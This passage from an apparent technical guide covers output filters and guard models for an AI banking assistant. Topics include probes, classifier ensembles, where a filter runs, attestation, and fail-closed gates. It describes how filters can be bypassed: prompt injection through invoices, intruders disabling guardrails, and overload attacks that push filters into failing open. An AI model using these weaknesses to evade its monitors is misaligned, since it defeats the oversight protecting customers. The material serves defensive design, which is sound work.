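The list of allowed topics was as important as the list of forbidden ones. Including examples of allowed topics improved the filter's detection of attacks by more than 40% at a fixed limit on false alarms. At the bank, these examples would include many replies that correctly tell customers their own balances.

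The best filters were trained from the base version of Haiku, which had learned to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant. Sharma and colleagues think that assistant training gives a model its own idea of harm, which interferes with the definition the filter needs to learn. For example, the model may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous when the filter is supposed to block only chemical weapons. This is a small argument against reusing a finished chat assistant as the filter, whoever made it.

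### How a linear probe works

Unlike the other filters, a probe works from the first model's activations. Anthropic's version is the subject of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. As the first model processes each token, the probe takes the activations from all its layers and joins them into one long list, ψ. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

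z = W·ψ + b

The result z can be any number, and the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns it into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The probe is "linear" because it only multiplies and adds before this last step.

A single odd token can produce a high z in a harmless reply. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the values for the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₆) / 16

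In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number. The signal has to persist for a while before the probe raises an alarm.

Another difficulty was that each training example has one label for the whole exchange (the user's input and the model's output), but the probe must estimate the probability of harm at every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the shared beginning. Anthropic instead weights each position in proportion to e^z̄, so the positions where the probe's output most strongly indicates harm count most. The probe can then treat the beginning as harmless without penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily. This matches live use, where one alarm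 is enough to stop a reply.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about weapons. They set every filter to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, which was better than a small external classifier and almost as good as a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe did worse without the averaging, without the weighting, or with fewer layers.

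Khatri and colleagues got encouraging results with a simpler source of data, the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their probe is a small non-linear network with 12.6 million parameters. It scored an F1 of 82.7 on BeaverTails, slightly below WildGuard, and 83.5 on another collection, where WildGuard scored 81.9. Its 99.1 on a third collection is less impressive because the researchers used only the plainly worded prompts and left out the jailbreaks. They tested only one model and did not test the probe against attacks.

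### Combining a probe with an external classifier

The probe was most useful to Anthropic when combined with another classifier. When Cunningham and colleagues averaged its z with the Haiku classifier's, fewer attacks succeeded than with either filter alone. The pair also did better than two external classifiers together, although the second external classifier needed far more compute than the probe. This again appears to be because the probe and the Haiku classifier were less likely to fail on the same attacks. Their scores were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data.

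The company chose the mixing weights using the same attacks as in the comparison, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones. The version built for live use takes 55% of its score from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Human testers found one serious weakness in it in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in about 569,000 attempts on an older system with two external classifiers. The new rate is lower, but even at the older rate we would expect fewer than two weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. The human testing therefore can't show that the probe caused the improvement, and the comparison on recorded attacks is better evidence.

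The probe also depends on the first model because it can detect a danger only if the activations contain some trace of it. A model that helps someone make a weapon has probably represented the subject somewhere in its activations, even if a jailbreak has made it answer. But if a model mistakes a fraudster's phone number for the bank's, its activations may contain no sign of the mistake. An external filter that has the correct number could easily catch it.

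### A small specialist or an equal?

The case for a filter as capable as the first model is that the filter must understand what it is judging. If the first model writes a technical or disguised answer that the filter can't follow, the filter has to guess. Sharma and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Haiku filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of a set of fairly ordinary chemistry questions, but 26% of a set written for specialists. When they trained filters of several sizes, the larger ones detected more attacks and generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry at a fixed level of detection. Kim and colleagues saw a similar problem in their weaker judges, which marked down better models for correct answers that the judges themselves would have got wrong.

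Specialization can make up for much of a filter model's smaller size. Anthropic's improved Haiku filters were as robust as the original Sonnet ones and refused less of the ordinary traffic, though this was partly due to better training methods. OVHcloud reports that the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3Guard missed the same share of attacks, 20%. The largest had a false positive rate of 4%, compared with 6% for the smallest, and OVHcloud recommends it for subtler cases. These are a vendor's figures, with little detail about the test, but they suggest that a larger model sometimes raises fewer false alarms without detecting more attacks.

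Shared mistakes are also a drawback of choosing a second model as capable as the first. The most capable models make the most similar errors, so a frontier model from another developer may have a lower p2 but a higher r than a small specialist. Which effect is larger depends on how difficult the material is. For biology or cyberattacks, a weak filter's misunderstandings are probably a greater danger than shared mistakes.

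The bank's material is easier to filter. The filter needs the right records much more than advanced reasoning. A small model from a different family than the first, fine-tuned on the bank's own replies, would probably handle most of them well. The bank could keep a more capable model for the few replies that need interpretation, such as a long answer about who may act for a customer who has died.

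## Choosing where the second model runs

The bank can run its filter inside the assistant's own program, on another company's servers, or somewhere in between. The location affects who can tamper with the filter, who sees the customers' data, and what happens when a machine or a connection fails. It doesn't affect how well the model judges a reply, because the same weights and the same text give practically the same verdict in any data centre.

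To compare the placements, suppose an intruder has exploited a bug in the assistant's software, perhaps in the code that opens attachments, and can now run commands with that software's permissions. This is different from prompt injection, where the injected text reaches the filter wherever the filter runs, so moving the filter to a remote machine gives no protection against the fraudster's invoice. The two problems overlap only if the assistant can run code itself, because an injected instruction might then make it use its permissions to break in.

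A separate filter also needs the code that blocks rejected output to be somewhere an intruder can't reach. If that code is part of the assistant's program, an intruder who controls the program can ignore the filter's verdict and send customers anything.

### Inside the bank's own systems

Shieldstral, a guard model from the French company Mistral, can run in most of these places. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that fits on one graphics processor (GPU) with 16 GB of memory. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this reply contain account details of anyone except the customer named above?" The model answers with a single token. Code then computes a score from two numbers, z_yes and z_no, which express how strongly the model favours each answer:

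score = e^z_yes / (e^z_yes + e^z_no)

A score near 1 means that the reply probably breaks the policy.

Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* gives code for two set-ups. In the simpler one, which Mistral offers for prototypes, the application loads the filter model into its own memory. An intruder who gets into the application can then read the filter's instructions, raise the threshold or overwrite the verdict. The filter can also crash the assistant if it runs out of memory.

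For production, Mistral recommends a separate server program, which by default answers requests at an address on the same machine. The bank would normally put this server in a container, a package that gives a program its own files and a restricted view of the machine. The intruder could then send requests to the filter but couldn't read its memory or change its settings. However, containers on one machine share the core of the operating system, so anyone who takes over that core controls them all. Separate containers also don't help much if one stolen password is enough to replace both.

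The sample code for the server version would pass a reply whenever neither "yes" nor "no" is among the 20 most likely tokens. In that case it gives both a default value of −10, which produces a score of exactly 0.5, and it flags only scores above 0.5. The bank should change the code to block such replies.

If the second model runs on its own machine, the two models no longer share an operating system, but the same administrators can often access both machines. Separate cloud accounts are better because each has its own passwords and permissions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on protecting models and data in the cloud, describes an intruder who takes over the administrator account of a model's owner. The owner has encrypted the model's weights, but the intruder can decrypt them without breaking the encryption, by making a simple change to the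 access policy. An intruder could remove a filter with a similar change.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a filter called Bedrock Guardrails as part of Bedrock, its paid service for running AI models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* explains how an organisation can set the filter from one central account. AWS applies it to every Bedrock model call from the organisation's other accounts. Those accounts can't modify the filter, so an intruder in the assistant's account can't switch it off. But this protection covers only models that run on Bedrock, and AWS warns that an incorrect identifier in the central policy can leave the filter unenforced.

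The central account then needs the closest protection. The security software maker Elastic publishes a detection rule, *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* (2026), that raises an alert when someone deletes or changes a guardrail or the organisation-wide setting. Elastic also advises limiting the permissions for such changes to a few administrators. The rule ignores changes made with Terraform, a common tool for automated configuration, so the bank would have to review those separately.

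### What the bank gains and loses by staying in-house

An in-house filter keeps customer data inside the bank and avoids long network delays. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip to a data centre 6,000 km away takes at least 60 milliseconds. If an assistant made 20 requests to other systems while preparing one answer, and a filter at that distance checked each in turn, the network alone would add at least 1.2 seconds, which would be annoying in a telephone call but would make no difference to an email.

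The weights of an open model also stay the same until the bank replaces them, so the bank can reproduce an old verdict when a customer complains months later. But nobody updates the filter for the bank. If a new jailbreak becomes popular, the bank has to find a better model or fine-tune its own.

A power cut that stops both models is less serious than heavy traffic on shared GPUs, because it also stops the replies. Under heavy traffic, the first model may keep writing replies while the filter falls behind. The bank can avoid this by giving the filter its own GPU. A remote filter adds outages of its own. If the first model and the filter each work 99.9% of the time and fail at different times, the bank can send checked replies only about 99.8% of the time. In a 30-day month, that means about 86 minutes of interruption instead of 43.

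The main drawback of running the filter in-house is that someone who steals the password of an administrator with access to everything can alter the first model's instructions, the filter and the gate. An outside company's filter would keep returning correct verdicts, but the intruder could still disconnect it from the gate. So the bank has to divide administrators' permissions wherever the filter runs.

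### The model provider's built-in filter

If the bank rents its first model, the provider may already filter the output. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, Azure OpenAI, runs both the prompt and the reply through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It rates the severity of each category as safe, low, medium or high. Other classifiers can detect jailbreaks, copyrighted text and personal information.

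The main advantage of a built-in filter is that no additional company sees the data, since the provider already has to process the prompt to produce a reply. An intruder in the bank's software can't access the classifiers themselves but might be able to access their settings. Microsoft lets all customers change the severity thresholds, but they need its approval to turn the filter partly or fully off. Changing the configuration requires an account owner's role or higher, so the assistant's ordinary software account should never have that level of access.

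Even an honest administrator could weaken the filter by mistake. The "Low" threshold flags everything of low severity and above, while "High" flags only the most severe content, yet Microsoft describes "Low" as the least restrictive and "High" as the most. An administrator who trusted those descriptions and wanted the strictest filter would choose "High", which is the weakest.

A built-in filter has to suit all the provider's customers. Azure's can recognise personal information, but none of its published categories covers whether the recipient is entitled to it. The filter also does not cover Azure's audio models, so a bank that added speech transcription would need another check. If the filter fails or takes too long, Azure completes the request unfiltered and reports the error in the response, so the bank's gate must check for it.

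### An independent remote service

The bank can also send its replies to a filter run by a company other than the first model's provider. Bedrock Guardrails can filter output from models outside AWS, including OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The customer can describe forbidden topics in ordinary language, and one of AWS's examples is a banking assistant that should avoid investment advice.

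AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes the exchange. The bank's software sends the text, says whether it is input or output, and names the guardrail and version to use. The service checks the text without calling any first model. If it finds nothing, it returns the action "NONE" and an empty list of outputs, so the gate should release its own copy of the reply. Otherwise, it returns either a prewritten message or the text with some details masked, such as "{NAME}" in place of a name. The response also includes the detected details in full, so the bank shouldn't copy it into ordinary logs.

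AWS maintains the service, and the bank needs no GPUs of its own. A provider with many customers can also spot a new kind of attack early and improve the filter for everyone. But if the guardrail is in the same AWS account as the assistant, an intruder who becomes an administrator there can still weaken it, so the bank should put the guardrail in a separate account.

The main cost is that a second company receives the customers' data, including the emails and account records that the filter needs as context.

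The choice of filter can also affect where the data goes. AWS offers Bedrock Guardrails in two tiers, Classic and Standard. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes Standard as more robust, especially against prompt attacks. Standard also supports many languages, while Classic supports only English, French and Spanish. But customers who use Standard must agree to cross-Region inference, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). AWS may then process their prompts and outputs outside the Region they chose, though within the same broad geography, such as the United States. A bank that must keep its data in one Region may therefore have to use Classic.

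### Sending less and controlling what the service keeps

The bank can reduce this disclosure by redacting replies before sending them. Its software already holds the customer's record, so ordinary code can find her name, address and account numbers and replace them with placeholders. The placeholders must preserve the information the filter needs. If the code replaced every telephone number with "[PHONE]", the filter couldn't distinguish the fraudster's number from the bank's. The code should write "[BANK'S FRAUD DESK]" for the number on the bank's own list and "[UNKNOWN NUMBER]" for any other. If the code finds another customer's account number, the gate can block the reply without calling a model.

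Ordinary text is harder to redact. A customer who mentions that she runs the only bakery in a village has identified herself without giving her name. A small local model can look for such passages, and one of Mistral's example policies for Shieldstral is for detecting personally identifiable information in a text. But a local model that did this reliably could probably do much of the remote filter's work too.

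A remote service has to receive private text before it can redact it. For example, Bedrock Guardrails can mask a name before the customer sees it, but AWS already has the name by then.

The bank also needs to know what the service stores. Microsoft says it doesn't store prompts or replies for content filtering. But Azure also has an abuse-monitoring system, which by default may save a sample of flagged prompts and replies for human review. A bank that read only the filter's terms would miss this monitoring, which some large customers can apply to change. For some hosted models, Microsoft promises not to share prompts and replies with the company that made the model. The bank's contract should cover every system that handles its text, including how long each one keeps the text and who can read it.

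Encryption hides the content of messages but not their length, so an encrypted connection can still leak information. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) surveys 120 studies of the security of language models offered as services. In one study, researchers used only the lengths of data packets to reconstruct 29% of the encrypted responses from commercial assistants that sent one token per packet, and to identify the topic of 55%. The bank can avoid most of this problem by sending each reply to the filter in one piece. It should also pad the verdicts to equal length, since "unsafe" is two letters longer than "safe".

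Data could also leak to other customers of the same service. Many services store parts of earlier prompts to respond faster, and differences in response time can reveal what another customer sent. In late 2024, an audit cited by Zhou and colleagues detected such storage at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of those 8 shared it between customers. The bank should ask for separate storage, particularly if its filter prompts begin with customer records.

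### Checking who is at the other end

When software opens an encrypted connection, usually only the server proves its identity, with a certificate signed by a trusted authority. A remote filter should use mutual authentication, in which the client presents a certificate too. If the client didn't check the filter's certificate, an impostor could take the filter's place, read every reply and return "safe" each time. Strangers could use the filter to find out which wordings it accepts if it didn't check the client's certificate.

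*Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) describes a demonstration application that calls a local copy of Shieldstral. By default, it uses an unencrypted local address and the word "unused" in place of a secret key. These settings are reasonable while the filter and the application share a machine, but if the bank moved the filter to another machine and changed only the address, it would have no protection against impostors or eavesdroppers.

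### What confidential computing proves

A certificate shows whose server the bank is talking to, but not what the server does with the data. Confidential computing can provide some of this information. It uses a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer that the hardware shields from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the people who run it. The hardware can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement about the code inside. In one of the designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a request works like this:

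1. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code that it loads into the protected environment.
2. It signs a document that contains the fingerprint and an encryption key belonging to that environment.
3. The bank's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code the bank has approved.
4. If they match, the software encrypts the reply with the key, so that only the protected environment can read it.

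Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a mutual version, in which the model's owner also checks the environment before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. The model's owner and the bank can then both use a cloud company's computers without letting that company see the weights or the replies.

The protection has to extend all the way to the model. If the provider decrypts the text when it arrives and then forwards it to the protected environment, the provider can read everything. The data also has to reach the GPU safely. NVIDIA's H100 can decrypt data inside its own protected memory. A provider can also connect an ordinary GPU to a protected main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach isn't fully secure.

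A valid attestation proves that genuine hardware loaded code with a particular fingerprint, but not that the code is harmless. The bank must also inspect the source code, or trust somebody who has, and confirm that it produces a program with that fingerprint. The simplest way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program.

The fingerprint might not identify the filter model either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design uses a general program that can load many models and receives their weights separately. An attestation of that program alone would stay the same if the filter model changed, so the bank should also insist on a fingerprint of the weights.

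Even a complete attestation doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because a genuine, unaltered filter can still mistake the fraudster's invoice for a real one. The provider can also switch the service off at any time, and the guarantee depends on the manufacturer keeping its signing key secret. Researchers have found ways to extract information from protected environments indirectly, for example by measuring how the hardware behaves while it runs.

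Zhou and colleagues report that providing these guarantees slows most language-model requests by less than 7% on GPUs of the H100's generation. But the bank can't add the protection itself. Their survey covers 50 defences, and all those that use hardware or cryptography to protect customers against the provider need the provider's cooperation.

Cryptography can in principle let servers run a model without seeing its input, which removes the need to trust the hardware. But one such system took about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. With a one-token verdict for each reply, the bank's daily traffic would take 500,000 minutes to check, which would require about 350 copies of the system running around the clock.

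### When the remote model changes

The operator of a remote filter can replace the model without telling its customers. Zhou and colleagues give a formal condition that an honest service should meet for every input x:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

M* is the model in the contract, and S is the system that actually answers. Since a model can give different answers to the same input, D measures the distance between M*'s and S's probability distributions over answers. D must be at most ε, a small allowance for harmless numerical differences between machines. A customer who sees only one answer at a time can't tell whether the service meets this condition.

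In mid-2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's openly available Llama models, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's own weights. A company might compress a model to make it cheaper to run, so this doesn't prove that anyone cheated. But after such a change, a bank could no longer rely on its earlier tests of the filter or the threshold it had set.

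The researchers detected the differences by comparing samples from each service with samples from the published weights. For a closed filter, the bank can only compare the service's current results with its earlier ones. Verdicts are easy to compare, so the bank could send the same 200 bad and 200 good replies every night, with invented customer details. An unchanged filter should return almost exactly the same verdicts, so if ten changed overnight, the bank would have good reason to question the provider.

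Some providers let customers choose which version of the filter to use. Since May 2026, Oracle's cloud customers have been able to name a version in each request, according to Oracle's *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026). Those who don't name one get the default. Version 1.0.1 is more accurate than 1.0.0 for content moderation and prompt injection, so customers who stay on an old version miss improvements. Oracle also eventually retires versions. The sensible course is to name a version, test its successor on the bank's own replies and then switch.

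Version numbers mean different things at different providers. Oracle's represents the behaviour of the protections. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* defines a version as a snapshot of the customer's guardrail, which preserves the customer's settings but may not preserve the classifiers behind them. The bank should get a written answer on whether the classifiers are preserved too.

### Remote does not mean independent

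In Eisele's demonstration, Shieldstral runs locally while the model that answers users runs on Mistral's servers, so an intruder in one system couldn't easily reach the other. But Mistral made both models, and it built Shieldstral partly by merging in one of its own general models. Models from one developer tend to make some of the same mistakes, so these two may as well.

Suppose the bank instead rents its first model and its filter from different developers, but through one cloud provider with a single account and key. The models may have fairly different blind spots, but an outage or a suspended account would stop both, and anyone who stole an administrator's password could change both.

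Azure's built-in filter is similar. Microsoft's classifiers may fail on different text than OpenAI's models do, but Microsoft runs both and also sells access to the model its filter checks. The bank therefore has to find out who made each model and who controls it, and it can't learn either from the server's address.

### Filters on the user's own device

The filter can also run on the device of the person who receives the output. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI and its partners released in 2022 for people to run on their own computers. It came with a safety checker, a classifier that compared each finished image with a list of unwanted, mainly sexual, concepts and blanked out the matches. Because users had the program and its code, they could remove the checker no matter how accurate it was, and many did.

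A filter on a machine that the user controls therefore works only if the user leaves it on. Someone who wants help forging payslips will switch it off. The intended victim of the false invoice has no reason to, and might want it to check messages from outside the bank too. This is now technically possible on a phone without sending private messages to anyone else, because litert-community's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, a version of Mistral's model, runs entirely on the device.

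The customer's phone is still the wrong place for the bank's main filter, because a reply has already left the bank by the time the phone checks it. If the reply contains a neighbour's balance, that balance is on the wrong person's phone even if the filter hides it.

### The bank's choice

The table compares the placements. The last column lists only the data that leaves because of the filter.

| Placement | Who runs it | What an intruder in the assistant's software can reach | Who can switch it off | What data leaves |
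|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same process | The team that runs the assistant | The filter's instructions, threshold and verdict | That team, or the intruder | None |
| Separate container | The team that runs the machine | The filter's address for requests, or everything after taking over the machine | The machine's administrators | None |
| Separate machine or cloud account | Preferably the bank's security team | The address for requests | The administrators of that machine or account | None, or copies to the bank's own cloud provider |
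| Built-in filter | The first model's provider | Its settings, with a sufficiently powerful account | The provider, or the customer if the provider allows it | Nothing that the provider doesn't already have |
| Independent remote service | Another company | A key for submitting text | That company, or the administrators of the bank's account there | Replies and any emails or records the filter needs |
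| User's device | The user | Nothing on the device | The user | None from the device, but the reply has already left the bank |

Suppose the bank rents its first model from a cloud provider. The provider already receives every email and account record, so the bank should leave the provider's built-in filter on. Doing so discloses no additional data and can stop abusive or violent replies, but the bank still needs a filter with access to its records.

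An independent remote service could check the replies, but the bank would have to send 100,000 of them a day to a second company, many with account details. The judgements are fairly simple, and a small guard model can probably make them, so the bank should run one itself. The model and the gate should sit in a separate cloud account that only the bank's security team administers. Shieldstral is one candidate, unless the assistant already uses a Mistral model.

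The bank's traffic averages about 1.2 replies a second, or about 6 a second if the busiest hour has five times the average. At that rate, and with each verdict only one token long, a few GPUs should be enough, though the bank would have to measure this with its own emails. It also needs a spare machine so that one failure doesn't stop the replies.

The bank can still use a remote service in a limited way. If the local filter marks 1% of replies as doubtful and the staff can't keep up, the bank can redact those 1,000 replies and send them to an independent service for a second opinion. This wouldn't catch bad replies that the local filter confidently passes, so the bank could also redact and send a random sample of the passed replies, perhaps 500 a day. Staff would read the cases where the two filters disagreed and use them to improve the local one.

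A small bank with no staff to maintain GPUs might reasonably use the independent service for everything. It would need to be stricter about redaction and storage terms, specify a fixed version of the filter, and keep the service's administrator password away from the people and programs that run the assistant. It should also choose a service that offers attestation, if it can find one whose filter is good enough.

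## Making sure nothing leaves unchecked

The bank's filter can judge every reply correctly and still protect nobody, because a verdict is only a piece of text. The protection comes from the gate, which refuses to send a reply until it has a verdict of "safe". For this to work, four conditions have to hold:

1. Every output passes through the gate.
2. The text the gate releases is exactly the text the filter read.
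3. The verdict belongs to that text and really came from the filter.
4. If the filter gives no verdict, the gate does something that the bank chose in advance.

Neither model should control the gate. If the first model were responsible for calling the filter before sending anything, instructions in the fraudster's invoice could make it skip the call. Letting the filter send the replies carries a similar risk, since it reads text from the same invoice. The gate doesn't interpret the invoice, so it can't follow instructions written there.

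### Every way out

Besides an assistant's replies, AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* lists messages to other AI agents, writes to the assistant's memory, and audit logs as outputs. It describes filtering only user-facing output as a common mistake. The guidance is about leaked personal data and passwords. It leaves out requests to other systems (tool calls), which the bank's gate must also hold for checking.

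| Output | What could go wrong | What the check should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The customer gets a neighbour's balance or a fraudster's number | The recipient is entitled to the details, and the contact details are the bank's |
| Tool call | The assistant changes an address because an attachment told it to | The customer asked for this change |
| Memory | A planted instruction returns in later conversations | The note contains facts about the case, not instructions |
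| Message to another agent | The other agent trusts text that came from a stranger | The message contains only what the other agent needs |
| Log | Staff without permission can read account details | Account details are masked |

The bank has to check text before storing it. In AWS's memory service, for example, the built-in long-term memory filters out personal information by default, but the short-term memory keeps the original text. Logs are harder to handle because staff who review blocked replies need to see the text that triggered the filter. The bank can keep those replies in a separate store that few people can access and put only the type of problem, the action taken and the destination in the ordinary log. AWS recommends recording these three things and raising an alarm when detections increase, which may be a sign of prompt injection.

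The most reliable way to close other routes is to give the gate the only password for the mail server and the only key that the bank's other systems accept. The assistant's software can then put drafts in a queue but can't send them. If a developer later adds text-message reminders and forgets about the gate, the messages will fail. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) applies the same principle to robots controlled by language models. Commands must pass through the checking program to reach the motors, so the robot doesn't carry out the model's raw command if the checker crashes.

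### The text checked is the text released

Software often changes a reply just before sending it, such as by adding a greeting, translating it or cutting it to length, and any of these can change the meaning. For example, cutting the first word of "Don't call this number unless you have checked it on our website" would leave dangerous advice. The bank should do all the formatting first, then check the finished message and send it unaltered.

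The gate should also keep its own copy of the message. If it fetched the draft again from storage that the assistant's software can write to, the draft might have changed since the check. Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" error.

The filter has to read the whole message, including the subject line, any attachments and the addresses behind links. Every filter model has a maximum input length, and some software silently drops whatever exceeds it, so the gate should block any message too long for the filter. Formatted emails are harder to check because what appears on the customer's screen can differ from the code the filter reads. Sending plain text avoids most of that problem.

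### Tying the verdict to the text

In its busiest hour, the bank checks about six replies a second, so several checks may be running at once. If the gate matched verdicts to replies by their order of arrival, one late verdict would shift every verdict after it to the wrong reply, and a bad reply could go out because the gate had given it another reply's "safe" verdict.

To prevent this, each verdict can carry a cryptographic hash of the reply, H(reply). This is a short fingerprint that ordinary code computes from the text, and changing even one character gives a different fingerprint. The verdict should name the recipient too, because the filter judged the reply for that person only. The filter's server then adds a message authentication code (MAC), a value that only a holder of the secret key k can compute:

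record = (H(reply), recipient, verdict, time, serial number)

tag = MAC(k, record)

The gate, which also has k, recomputes the fingerprint and the tag. It rejects the verdict if either differs from the one it received, if the timestamp is too old, or if it has seen the serial number before. Ordinary code on the filter's server should build the record, with the model supplying only the label, because a manipulated model that wrote the whole record could make it refer to a different reply.

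If the gate calls the filter directly over a mutually authenticated connection and waits for the answer, the connection already provides much of the tag's protection. The tag becomes important when verdicts pass through a queue or through software that an intruder might control.

*ToolFence* (2026) applies a similar rule to tool calls. In one example, a user asks an assistant to add one unit of product P17 to a shopping cart. The system creates a permission that allows a single call for that product. An injected request for product P99 fails because the permission doesn't cover it, and a second request for P17 fails because the first used up the permission. At the bank, permission to change an address should specify the customer and the new address, and work only once. It should also expire soon, in case the customer reports in the meantime that someone has taken over her email account.

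### Failing closed and failing open

When the filter gives no answer, a gate that *fails closed* blocks the output, and one that *fails open* releases it. According to Microsoft, Azure's built-in filter fails open, and the unfiltered response still arrives with status code 200, the usual code for success.

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026), a filter for the prompts that programmers send to coding assistants, uses a typical rule for failing closed. It blocks a prompt if the filter model takes more than 10 seconds, the connection fails, or the answer is unreadable or contains an unknown decision. The time limit is generous, since half the checks took 669 milliseconds or less and 95% took no more than about 2.4 seconds.

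The rule about unreadable answers can create a lot of work for staff. Only 89.9% of the filter model's 927 test answers were valid JSON, the data format that the system required, and the researchers used more lenient code to extract decisions from the rest. If the bank's filter produced invalid JSON as often and the gate accepted only valid JSON, the gate would block about 10,000 replies a day, which would take staff 21 shifts to check. Two of the other three models Park and colleagues tested always produced valid JSON. The bank should choose a filter like those, or one that answers with a single token, before it enforces the rule.

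Outages are a different matter. A filter that works 99.9% of the time is out of action for about 43 minutes a month, during which the bank writes about 3,000 replies. If the gate fails closed, those customers wait a little longer for an email, and most won't notice. If it fails open, 3,000 replies go out unchecked. With planted instructions in one email per thousand and a success rate of 0.21%, as in the earlier example, the expected number of successful injections among them is

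3,000 × 0.001 × 0.0021 ≈ 0.006

or about one every 13 years. Accidental leaks would be more common. If one reply in 10,000 contained the wrong customer's record, three or four a year would get out. This is still not many, so failing open can look like a sensible way to avoid delays.

However, the calculation assumes that outages happen at random, and an attacker can try to cause one. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that attackers can make a guardrail model use 13 to 63 times its normal computation without reaching a verdict. The bank's gate should therefore fail closed. If it failed open, a fraudster who overloaded the filter this way would face only the first model, and could send as many invoices as he liked until the filter recovered.

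But the fraudster can now use the overload to stop the bank from answering its customers. The bank can reduce the damage by limiting the length of each verdict and the time the filter spends on it. It can also limit how many emails from one sender it processes at once, so that a flood from one address delays only that sender. If a check times out, the bank can retry it once, as it does with malformed verdicts, before sending it to staff.

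*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes a compromise in which high-risk actions fail closed, while lower-risk ones may fail open if the system logs them and alerts someone. After repeated timeouts, a "circuit breaker" puts the whole system into a reduced mode so that it doesn't keep waiting for a filter that isn't working. Letting low-risk actions through requires a reliable way to identify them. A seemingly safe reply about opening hours could contain the fraudster's number just as easily as a reply about an invoice. The bank should therefore treat all newly generated text as high-risk. In reduced mode, it should send a prewritten message saying that an answer will take longer than usual.

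Some actions are too urgent to wait for the filter. AuthGuard-R allows a robot a few emergency actions that its operators have approved in advance, such as stopping, returning to a safe position or asking a person for help. Similarly, a customer should be able to freeze a stolen card through a fixed button in the bank's app, which needs neither model.

### Checking text while the customer reads it

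Suppose the bank adds a chat window to its website. Chat assistants usually stream their answers, showing the text as the first model generates it. This makes them feel much faster, but a gate that waits for the complete answer removes that benefit.

The usual solution is to check the answer in blocks. The gate collects a block of n tokens, sends it to the filter along with everything before it, and shows it to the customer if the verdict is "safe". If the first model generates v tokens a second and a check takes c seconds, the first text appears after

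n/v + c

seconds. At 80 tokens a second, with 40-token blocks and a check of 150 milliseconds, this is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 seconds. The first model can continue writing during the check, so the filter keeps up as long as n/v is at least c. Here that requires blocks of at least 12 tokens.

The table gives the results for an answer of 320 tokens, assuming that the filter checks one block at a time.

| Method | First text | Complete answer | Text shown before its check |
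|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer | 4.15 s | 4.15 s | None |
| Check 40-token blocks | 0.65 s | 4.15 s | None |
| Check 10-token blocks | 0.28 s | 4.93 s | None |
| Show first, with the verdict one second behind | Almost at once | 4.00 s | About 80 tokens |

Smaller blocks show the first words sooner, but with 10-token blocks the filter falls steadily behind and the answer takes longer to finish. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a simulation with blocks of about one sentence. An average answer needed 16 checks of 36 milliseconds each, so pausing the first model for every check added 576 milliseconds in total. Letting it continue during the checks added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of 20 to 160 tokens a second.

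Checking in blocks has two drawbacks that the table doesn't show. The gate can't take back blocks it has already released if the answer becomes harmful later. The filter also raises more false alarms, because it can make a mistake on each block, often on a sentence that only makes sense with the next one. In Yu and colleagues' tests, one version of Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 95.3 on the complete answers in a collection called StreamSafe. When it checked the same kind of answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at least once.

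Training on incomplete answers helps a lot. Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard this way, and across five test collections it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences while flagging 7.41% of safe ones. That false alarm rate would be far too high for the bank's chat, though the collections probably contain many more borderline answers than ordinary conversations do. The researchers also built StreamSafe, so its results may favour their model.

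### Showing first and checking afterwards

The alternative is to show the text immediately and withdraw it if the filter flags it. If the verdict comes one second after the text, the customer may see 80 unchecked tokens, or about 60 words, which is enough to include a telephone number. FINOS mentions this approach but advises carefully assessing how sensitive the information is and who the users are. Deleting text from the screen doesn't help if the customer has already read it or started dialling. A program that receives the text may act on it even faster, so the gate should always hold a tool call until the filter has checked all of it.

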